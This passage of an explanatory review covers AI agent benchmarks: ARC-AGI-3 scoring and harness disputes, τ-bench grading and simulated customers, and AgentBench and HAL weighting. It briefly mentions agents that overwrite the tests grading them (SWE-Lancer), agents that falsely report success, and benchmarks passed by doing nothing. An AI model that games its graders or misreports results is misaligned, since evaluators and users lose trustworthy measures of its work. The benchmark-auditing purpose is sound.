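Because the ratio is squared, the score falls quickly as an agent takes more actions. An agent that finishes every level of every game in twice the human number of actions scores (1/2)², or 25 per cent. At ten times the human number, it would score 1 per cent. In practice, ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human number to save money, so a completed level always earns at least 4 per cent.

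Here is an invented game with six levels, where the weights add up to 21.

| Level (weight) | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (capped from 1.44) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 11.51 out of 21, so the agent scores 55 per cent. Because it missed the last level, it couldn't have scored more than 15/21, or 71 per cent, however efficiently it played the rest.

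Using four times as many actions as a person on level 1 lowered this agent's score by only 4.5 points. The same inefficiency on level 6 would have lowered it by 27 points. ARC Prize gave early levels less weight because they are easy and can sometimes be won by chance, but this also reduces the penalty for exploring thoroughly at the start, when exploring is usually most useful.

The baseline includes the actions people took to learn how a game works, so an agent that also has to learn the game can still reach 100 per cent. This differs from a bandit problem, where no learner is guaranteed zero regret.

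Like average regret, though, the score can be the same for agents that went wrong in different ways. An agent that plays the first four of six levels as efficiently as a person and then gets completely stuck scores about 48 per cent, and so does one that finishes all six but uses 45 per cent more actions than a person on each. ARC Prize lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as the four abilities the games require, but only the recordings of individual runs can show which an agent lacked.

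The score also excludes everything that happens between actions. An agent can reason for an hour or simulate a thousand possible moves before making one, and this counts as a single action.

### A new baseline and an ambiguous cap

The baseline for each level was originally the action count of the second-best human player. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced this with the median human action count after finding a level where an early choice, made without enough information, could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve. Under the original baseline, an agent that chose unluckily would lose a large part of its score.

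Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 70 actions. The baseline rises from 25 to 40, and an agent that takes 40 actions now scores 100 per cent instead of 39. ARC Prize described the effect as marginal, about half a percentage point. It was that small mainly because the models' scores were close to zero at the time, and it is large for agents near human efficiency.

Using the median player as the baseline instead of the second-best makes no difference on the hardest levels, because when only two or three people complete a level, the median player under ARC Prize's rule is also the second-best. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people completed the last level, which has the greatest weight. The baseline there comes from an unusually capable or persistent minority, so calling it the "median human" is misleading.

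The April update also raised the maximum level score from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one poor level no longer prevents an otherwise excellent player from reaching 100. ARC Prize's descriptions of this cap are inconsistent. The documentation caps the level score itself, as in the formula above, and the April announcement and the paper's text also give 115 per cent as the maximum. The paper's equation instead caps the ratio before squaring it, as min(1.15, h/a)², which allows a level score of 132 per cent. The first version is probably the one in use, since three of the four descriptions match it.

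In the invented game, the equation would give 57 per cent instead of 55. The difference can be larger for high scores. Suppose an agent reaches the cap on the first five of six levels. It could still score 100 per cent for the game while using 1.26 times as many actions as a person on the last level under the documented rule, or 2.27 times as many under the equation. Under either rule, a perfect score doesn't require matching the human baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described it that way.

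### From below 1 per cent to 100

The leading models did very poorly at these games in March 2026. The table shows their scores on the semi-private games with two kinds of harness, which differ in what they preserve between actions. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Minimal harness | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
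| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the public games, an agent that completed only the first (tutorial) level of each, as efficiently as a person, would score 3.5 per cent. The models tested in March scored below 1 per cent. If the semi-private games have similar numbers of levels, those models failed most of the tutorials or completed them very inefficiently. Scores had changed little two months later, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7.

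Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels when run with its provider's memory features and the highest reasoning setting. On average, it used about half as many actions per level as the baseline.

The December scores come from a news report (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*) on results that ARC Prize released at the start of the month. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent.

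*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) uses ARC Prize's logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. This seems plausible, since fewer than half of the attempts ended with the game solved. A model scoring 63 per cent would therefore beat the average tester, though it would still be far below the official human reference of 100. The estimate covers only the public games, so it is only roughly comparable with semi-private scores.

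ARC Prize found that a leading model almost always either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to solve the games eventually but to need many more actions than people. If that is right, counting actions has added less than its designers hoped. The count still penalizes brute-force search, but the leading models' scores mostly reflect how many levels they complete.

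### What each harness keeps

ARC Prize's minimal harness, which it calls Standard, keeps the notes a model writes in its visible replies but discards the private reasoning the model produces before each reply. OpenAI examined the version in use in July and found that it also dropped the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, fewer than 43 grids would fit, while a whole game can take hundreds of actions.

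The alternative, Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a model's provider built for its own products. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the older part instead of deleting it, a process called compaction.

OpenAI tried these two features with GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI says that with the official harness, the model had to work out the game again at every step.

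ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show an even larger effect.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The often-quoted scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are the best results in their respective columns, but they come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the second score is 98.6 per cent. ARC Prize's policy is to run each configuration once, so differences of a point or two within the right-hand column are probably noise.

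With the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which this harness keeps. A little private reasoning may be worse than none if the model loses it after every action.

The bottom row also suggests that preserving private reasoning doesn't explain the whole gain. The score there rose by more than 60 points, and if the model did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve. Better handling of long histories would then have to account for most of the gain. OpenAI's experiment can't separate the two features either, because it switched both on together.

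### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize favors the minimal harness because it gives every model the same interface and excludes human help. A developer who knows the games can write strategies into the harness, and the score would then measure the developer's ingenuity as well as the model's ability. ARC Prize also argues that a truly general system shouldn't need special support for each new kind of task.

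Its main evidence is an early experiment in which ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest. One harness, from Duke University, let the model search its past observations by writing Python code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version of the game tr87 with this harness and 0.0 per cent without it. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness.

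The result for tr87 rules out one explanation for the low scores, because the model could evidently read grids presented as text. ARC Prize also concludes that engineered harnesses do well on games their builders have seen but fail to carry over to others. These two games are weak evidence for that, and too few to settle it. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the builders had, so the harness did carry over to one unseen game. The other, bp35, is hard, since only 2 of 14 people solved it.

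OpenAI objects that the minimal harness handicaps its models in a way that customers never encounter. It trains the models to build on their earlier reasoning, which its products preserve and the harness deletes. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later tests on games that OpenAI didn't choose also support its objection.

Another argument for OpenAI's position follows from ARC Prize's own reasoning. ARC Prize warns against comparing people with an agent that can write and run code, because its human testers had no such tool. But those testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Taking this memory away from a model makes the comparison with people less fair, even if it makes the comparison between models simpler.

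The comparison between models may also be less fair than it looks. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If it did, the models were tested under different conditions even though the harness was nominally the same. The scores in the headline comparison also presumably come from different sets of games. OpenAI's 38.3 per cent comes from the public games, but Claude Opus 5's 30.2 per cent was about four times GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score and was described as quadrupling the record, which suggests that it comes from the semi-private games.

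In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet sensibly objected to harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He considered it tolerable for providers to use different settings as long as the settings and the cost were clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score with separate labels.

The right-hand column is the better guide to what a model can do in ordinary use, but most of its scores are within a few points of 100, so it no longer separates the leading models. The minimal harness still separates them. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20 points with the minimal harness and by 2.5 with the providers' features. Much of the 20-point gap may therefore reflect how well each model writes notes to itself, a narrower skill than learning an unfamiliar game.

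The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, wrongly gives the harness all the credit. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games in July, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the semi-private games in September. With the minimal harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent over the same period. The games and possibly the details of the harness differ in these comparisons, but much of such large increases must come from the model.

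A good harness can also help a much smaller model a great deal. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests ideas about a game's rules with short bursts of actions. It keeps confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, so they survive when the model's working memory fills up. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition. Faisal reports that the eventual winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. Competition entries may be designed specifically for these games, so these scores shouldn't be ranked with those in the table.

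### Hidden games and lookalikes

The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games, unlike decades-old text adventures, have no published walkthroughs. To show that the 25 public games can be solved by copying, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying human players' moves. ARC Prize never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard.

A high public score can also come from a legitimate method helped by selective reruns. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, this method scored about 99 per cent in July. They used the stronger model to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two scores. The agent therefore had a second chance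 at the games where it had done badly, whereas each human tester had only one.

The semi-private games are safer, though ARC Prize says they may leak over time because it has to send them to outside companies. It requires those companies not to keep the data. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private set, so the competition scores are the best protected.

Keeping games secret prevents a model from memorizing them, but a developer can still train a model on thousands of similar ones. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. During one evaluation, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, so the model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. To limit this, ARC-AGI-3's private games were made different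 from the public ones, with little overlap in their mechanics.

The format had been public since the 2025 preview, and people had submitted nearly a million results on the public games by April 2026. A model released in September could therefore have trained on plenty of material about this kind of game, while the human testers did not know beforehand what the test was. Its lower action counts may reflect some familiarity with the genre as well as faster learning, though there is no direct evidence that GPT-6 Astra or its rivals trained on similar games.

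ARC Prize looks for overfitting by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but its documents contradict each other about which set is harder. The April paper describes the public games as materially easier, and GPT-5.6 Sol did score higher on them, 13.3 per cent to 7.8. According to the testing policy in force in November, the public games are harder and semi-private scores should be higher. Without a settled view of how large the gap should be, a change in it provides little evidence about leakage.

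The other defence is to replace the games. ARC Prize releases a new version about once a year, and according to Faisal it aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than the discovery of fixed rules.

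## τ-bench: simulated customers, repeated trials and faulty graders

τ-bench (tau-bench) tests language models as customer-service agents. Unlike an agent in ARC-AGI-3, which has to discover the rules of a game, the agent gets its rules in writing and has to discover what the customer wants. It does this by talking with a second language model that plays the customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes the original version, made at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

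### One task from request to grade

The original benchmark has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can't read the database directly, but it has tools to look up records and to change them, for example by cancelling an order. It must also follow a written policy. The tools enforce part of the policy by returning an error, for example if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't on the customer's profile. The agent must apply the rest itself, for example by working out how many bags an airline passenger has to pay for.

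GPT-4 plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent never sees. One shop task should go like this:

1. The customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.
2. The agent identifies her from her name and postcode, then looks up the order and the prices.
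3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent tells her that she has to choose, and that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.
4. She chooses the return and confirms it. The agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.
5. She has nothing more to ask and sends a stop signal, which ends the run.

The grade is then

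r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required text, here "54.04" and "41.64", and 0 otherwise. An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only one of the amounts scores 0.

Comparing databases is objective and takes little work, but it works only if each task has exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those it rarely or never solved. The grade also doesn't depend on how the agent reached the outcome. If the agent had returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm, it would have broken the policy and still passed, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

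Extra lookups don't lower the grade in τ-bench, whereas every extra action in ARC-AGI-3 does. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4's airline runs with the reference solutions. Each extra or missing change to the data cut the odds of success by 96 per cent, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by only 19 per cent. The grading rule explains much of that difference.

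### The chance of succeeding every time

A shop that answers thousands of similar requests needs an agent that handles them correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore defined pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of [ C(c, k) / C(n, k) ]

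C(n, k) counts the possible groups of k attempts, and the fraction is the share of those groups that contain only successes. For a task that the agent solved in 6 of 8 attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 15/28, or 0.54. Squaring the success rate instead gives 0.56. That method overestimates pass^2 on average, because random variation in the success rate raises the average of its square.

If an agent has a 60 per cent chance of solving any task, and its attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.6⁸, or 1.7 per cent. GPT-4o solved 61.2 per cent of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was a little under 25 per cent, much higher than 1.7 per cent. This is because some tasks are easier than others, and an agent solves the easy ones repeatedly. The table shows three ways to reach an average of 60 per cent.

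| Chance of solving each task | All 8 attempts succeed | At least 1 of 8 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every task | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 90% for half the tasks, 30% for the other half | 21.5% | 97.1% |
| 100% for 60% of tasks, 0% for the rest | 60% | 60% |

GPT-4o's result resembles the mixed case. It could solve many of the tasks but not dependably.

The right-hand column shows pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It rises with k, while pass^k falls. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can identify the attempt that works. But when an agent wrongly cancels a customer's flight, it doesn't help the customer that another attempt would have gone well.

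pass^k doesn't depend on the agent alone. Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 and the customer's to 1, so much of the variation between attempts probably began with the customer's wording. A simulated customer that sometimes muddles its instructions lowers the agent's pass^k.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o scored highest of 12 models in 2024, with 61.2 per cent on the shop tasks and 35.2 per cent on the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues tested it without the policy document, its shop score fell only to 56.8 per cent, so common sense was enough for most of the shop tasks it could solve. In the airline version of this experiment, its score fell from 33.2 to 10.8 per cent.

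*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom company whose customers have tools of their own. The agent may have to talk a customer through changing a phone's settings because it can't change them itself. A program builds these tasks by combining small steps that it can check. According to the paper's conference summary, the best models solved 34 to 49 per cent of the new tasks and did about 20 per cent worse when they had to guide a customer than when they acted alone.

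Scores have since risen a lot. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 9,876 public leaderboard runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models succeeded in 78 per cent of airline runs, 78 per cent of shop runs and 89 per cent of telecom runs.

Sierra then added harder tasks. In its banking domain, the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.2 was the best model in March 2026, solving 25.5 per cent of the tasks on average and 9.3 per cent in all four attempts. When it was given the right documents, its average rose only to about 40 per cent, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later solved 37.4 per cent on average and 20.6 per cent in all four attempts. If all tasks were equally hard, it would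 have solved only 2 per cent in all four.

GPT-5.5 also made fewer than half as many searches as GPT-5.2, 9.1 per task compared with 19.4. Sierra attributes the improvement to more precise queries, and reports that strong agents search again when the conversation changes direction. The number of exploratory steps is a poor guide to their quality here, as it was on the maps with changing rules.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs the banking tasks independently, and its *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3 per cent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. The domain has 97 tasks, so less than one task separates the three. Agents do worse on phone calls than in text. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents solved 26 to 38 per cent of tasks when calls included background noise, accents and interruptions, while text agents that reason solved about 85 per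 cent.

### Changing only the customer

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote criteria for each task based on the customer's instructions and judged whether the customer had met them. The last column of the table shows how often the customer met all the criteria, averaged over the four domains. The other columns show the agent's success.

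| Customer played by | Telecom | Airline | Shop | Banking | Customer kept to its role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 45.4% | 86.4% |
| Gemma 31B | 91.2% | 84.0% | 76.3% | 43.3% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 88.0% | 85.1% | 45.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemma 26B | 83.3% | 88.0% | 72.8% | 43.8% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.7% | 80.0% | 71.9% | 41.2% | 75.2% |
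| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 44.3% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% | 45.4% | 59.9% |

The same agent's shop score ranged from 59 to 89 per cent across simulated customers. Each task was run only once per customer, but with 114 shop tasks, the error due to chance is about 3 to 5 points in each score. Many published comparisons between agents are based on differences much smaller than this 30-point range.

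The agent's score doesn't show whether the simulated customer followed its instructions. Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-5.4 mini broke their instructions about equally often when playing the customer, yet the agent did very well with one and badly with the other. Overall, the customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4 per cent of the successful runs.

The most common breach was giving information too early. The instructions tell the customer to wait until the agent asks, but one opened with a name and phone number. Early disclosure changed the agent's success rate by about 4 points on average. Among successful runs, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer did this, so the task tested less than intended. Customers abandoned or changed their goal less often, but the agent's success rate was 52 points lower when they did. In another run, Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane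 mode but never did.

The judge missed some breaches. In telecom, a program can check what the customer did, and it found 54 runs in which the customer skipped a required action. In 23 of those, the judge had found that the customer met every criterion. One of the two researchers checked a sample of the judgements, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Papers can also report scores on the same benchmark with different simulated customers and step limits. *τ-bench* originally used GPT-4 as the customer and stopped the agent after 30 actions. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a study of model training, used Claude Opus 4.6 as the customer in τ²-bench and allowed 300 steps.

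### Real people as customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of these conversations. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent. Short messages made up 29 per cent of those sent by people, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. People were also less polite than the simulated customers and gave fewer details at a time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the benchmark in "easy mode".

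Some of the gap may instead come from people playing the customer badly. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulated customers. A paid participant who forgets half of a script makes the agent fail the task. Real customers have no script to forget, so some of these failures couldn't happen in a real shop.

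Seshadri and colleagues tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 shop tasks, chosen so that its success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent and averaged 50. With participants in the United States, it averaged 45.2 per cent. The simulated results were therefore close overall, but they were much less accurate at particular levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it had never solved in five attempts with a simulated customer, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on those it had solved three times out of five.

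Bad luck can produce five failures in a row, and it probably explains part of the result for the hardest tasks. It explains the drop from 60 to 39 per cent less well, although each level contained only three tasks.

The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of those with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A benchmark with a single simulated customer can't detect such a difference.

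It isn't obvious how to make the simulated customer more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini using what they had learned about people. Some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

### An agent that does nothing

The customer can distort what happens in a run, and the grader can then misjudge the result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, propose the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which separates two requirements:

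- Task validity: an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to test.
- Outcome validity: the agent gets a passing grade if, and only if, it has solved the task.

τ-bench fails on both counts. In 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks, the database should stay as it is and the agent doesn't have to say anything in particular. For example, a customer may want a refund for a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that ends the conversation at once, without reading the request, also leaves the database unchanged and passes. It scores 38 per cent at the airline, more than GPT-4o's 35.2. An agent that prints out all the data gets 40 per cent there and 9.6 per cent in the shop, because its output includes some of the required text.

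pass^k makes the comparison worse. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^8 is also 38 per cent, while GPT-4o's score falls with every added attempt.

Zhu and colleagues say this overestimates performance by 38 per cent, but that is the most an agent could gain from the flaw. An agent that tries to help can still fail these tasks by granting the refund. The 38 per cent is more useful as a baseline, like the score of a random player in a game, and benchmarks with such tasks should report one.

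Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. They also used it to repair CVE-Bench, a test of computer hacking. The table lists some of the flaws they describe.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | 100% is possible without solving a task |
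| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores added wrong text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer), browser tasks | Real websites have changed since the designers wrote the checks | 28 points too low for one agent |
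| CVE-Bench, before repair | The grader looks for a command in a log without checking that it ran | 32.5% too high |

The OSWorld case shows that a faulty grader can also hide ability. (The next section looks at agents that actually exploit their graders.)

### Wrong answer keys

τ-bench received credit on the checklist for correct answer keys because Yao and colleagues had described checking them by hand. Later audits found that many were wrong. Cuadron and colleagues, at Amazon, give two examples of tasks that an agent fails by following the policy. In a shop task, the key requires the agent to exchange an item for an identical one, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the key requires the agent to give a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the policy allows this only after the agent has changed or cancelled the booking, which the customer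 didn't want.

Researchers at Princeton University list known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks on their page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*. Their cleaned set, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26. An agent that scores above 52 per cent on the original set must therefore have passed some of the faulty tasks. When a task's answer key contradicts the airline's policy, an agent can pass only by breaking the policy.

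The required text can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The agent made all the right changes and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed because the answer key required "1628", a total that included the cancelled reservations.

Errors like these also affect research that takes the grades as correct. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that agents reported success in 45 per cent of the airline runs that the grader had marked as failures, and in 47 per cent of such shop runs, but in only 3 per cent of such telecom runs. Some of the airline and shop agents may have been right and the grader wrong. The telecom tasks, which a program assembles from checkable steps, probably have fewer wrong answer keys. But telecom customers can also see whether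 their phone works, which makes a false report of success less likely.

Sierra has since corrected the airline, shop and telecom tasks by replacing wrong expected actions, clarifying ambiguous instructions and tightening the grading criteria. It used Amazon's audit and contributions from Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* counts more than 75 fixes to airline and shop tasks. If each fix concerns a different task, nearly half of those tasks changed, so scores from before and after the corrections aren't comparable.

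Correcting the answer key alone doesn't stop an agent from passing some tasks by doing nothing, because the right outcome of those tasks is an unchanged database. The version run by the UK AI Security Institute also checks for particular tool calls in several domains, which can catch such an agent when the task requires a lookup. In one domain, a language model judges whether the agent met goals written in plain language, and that model can also make mistakes.

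Zhou and colleagues also asked their participants whether the agent had succeeded. The participants called 70.6 per cent of the failed runs successful, and 33 per cent of the passed runs unsuccessful or only partly successful. If both figures use the same definition of success, people were about as likely to approve of a run that the grader had failed as of one it had passed. The participants aren't necessarily right, because a customer can't see the database and may be pleased with a refund that the policy forbids. The grader could also be wrong, because these were the original tasks, including those with faulty keys. But in either case, a company can't infer customer satisfaction from a τ-bench score.

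## AgentBench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: comparing agents across many environments

A high τ-bench score shows that an agent can serve customers at a few fictional companies, but not whether it can repair software or search the web. Test suites that span many environments are meant to measure a wider range of abilities. Their designers have to combine different kinds of scores, keep conditions comparable across environments, and pay for thousands of runs.

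### Eight environments and one number

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight text environments. Three involve code: an operating system's command line, databases, and a large collection of linked facts. Three are games: a card game about battling fish, puzzles in which the player reconstructs a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions, and the household chores of ALFWorld. The other two are an online shop and a set of web-browsing tasks.

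The environments don't share a measure. Some count solved tasks, while the puzzles count how much of the story the player has uncovered. The models averaged 30.7 points in the shop and only 3.5 in the puzzles. In a plain average, the shop would supply 28 per cent of a typical model's total and the puzzles 3 per cent. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average that the 27 models got in that environment:

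overall score = (1/8) Σₑ sₑ / mₑ

Here sₑ is the model's score in environment e, and mₑ is the average score of all 27 models in that environment. A model that is average in every environment scores 1. GPT-4 had the highest score, 4.01.

This choice of weights can change who wins. In the invented example below, there are only two environments.

| Model | Shop | Puzzles | Plain average | Divided by averages of 30 and 4 | Divided by averages of 30 and 12 |
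|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 32.0 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| B | 45 | 8 | 26.5 | 1.75 | 1.08 |

Model A has the higher unweighted average. Model B leads when the weights come from a group of models that score poorly on puzzles, because each puzzle point counts 7.5 times as much as a shop point. If the group had been better at puzzles, A would lead.

The published ranking is just as sensitive to which models are used to set the weights. Claude 2 came second with 2.49, followed by the first Claude with 2.44 and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 2.32. The weights came from all 27 models, 19 of which were open, most of them weak. If the weights came from the eight commercial models alone, the order of those three would reverse.

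Liu and colleagues fixed the weights so that later studies could use the same scale. As a result, the tasks that models did poorly on in 2023 still count for more. If a model got full marks on every task, the 50 puzzles would make up 35 per cent of its overall score and the 200 shopping tasks 4 per cent.

Many of the original scores measured whether the model followed the required format. On average, 53 per cent of database runs ended because the model's reply was malformed, and 64 per cent of household runs ended because the model chose an action that the environment didn't allow. Researchers still use the environments, for example in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026). *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave AgentBench full marks for stating its weights, but noted that the AgentBench paper doesn't identify the exact version of the environments'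 software.

### Credit for unfinished tasks

*AgentBoard* (2024), a suite of nine text environments, added a progress rate that gives credit for completing part of a task, as the checkpoints in TextQuests do. If one agent always completes four of a task's five parts and another always stops after the first, both have a success rate of 0, but their progress rates are 0.8 and 0.2.

As in NetHack, measuring partial progress is most useful when success rates are close to zero. The score depends on how the designers divide up a task, and using it means assuming that partial work has value. An agent that finds the right flight but never books it gets credit for progress, even though the traveller has no ticket.

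### Models, harnesses and benchmarks in one design

AgentBench used one simple harness for every model, while the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) varies both the model and the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web use, scientific work and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. Previously, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness, so on the other seven, an apparent difference between two models could easily have come from their harnesses.

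Most benchmarks on the leaderboard have only one or two harnesses, and the team left out Claude Opus 4.1 on one web benchmark because those runs would have cost about $20,000. Where the same models ran in both a general-purpose harness and one built for the benchmark, the specialized harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

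In HAL's best-known result, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons of the same model with less and more reasoning. The paper's abstract reports that more reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, which is an overstatement because the 21 include ties. Even if none were ties, 21 or more reductions would occur by chance about one time in five if accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall. The result is good evidence that extra reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but weak evidence that it hurt them. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also only 4,096 tokens.

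### Why plot accuracy against cost?

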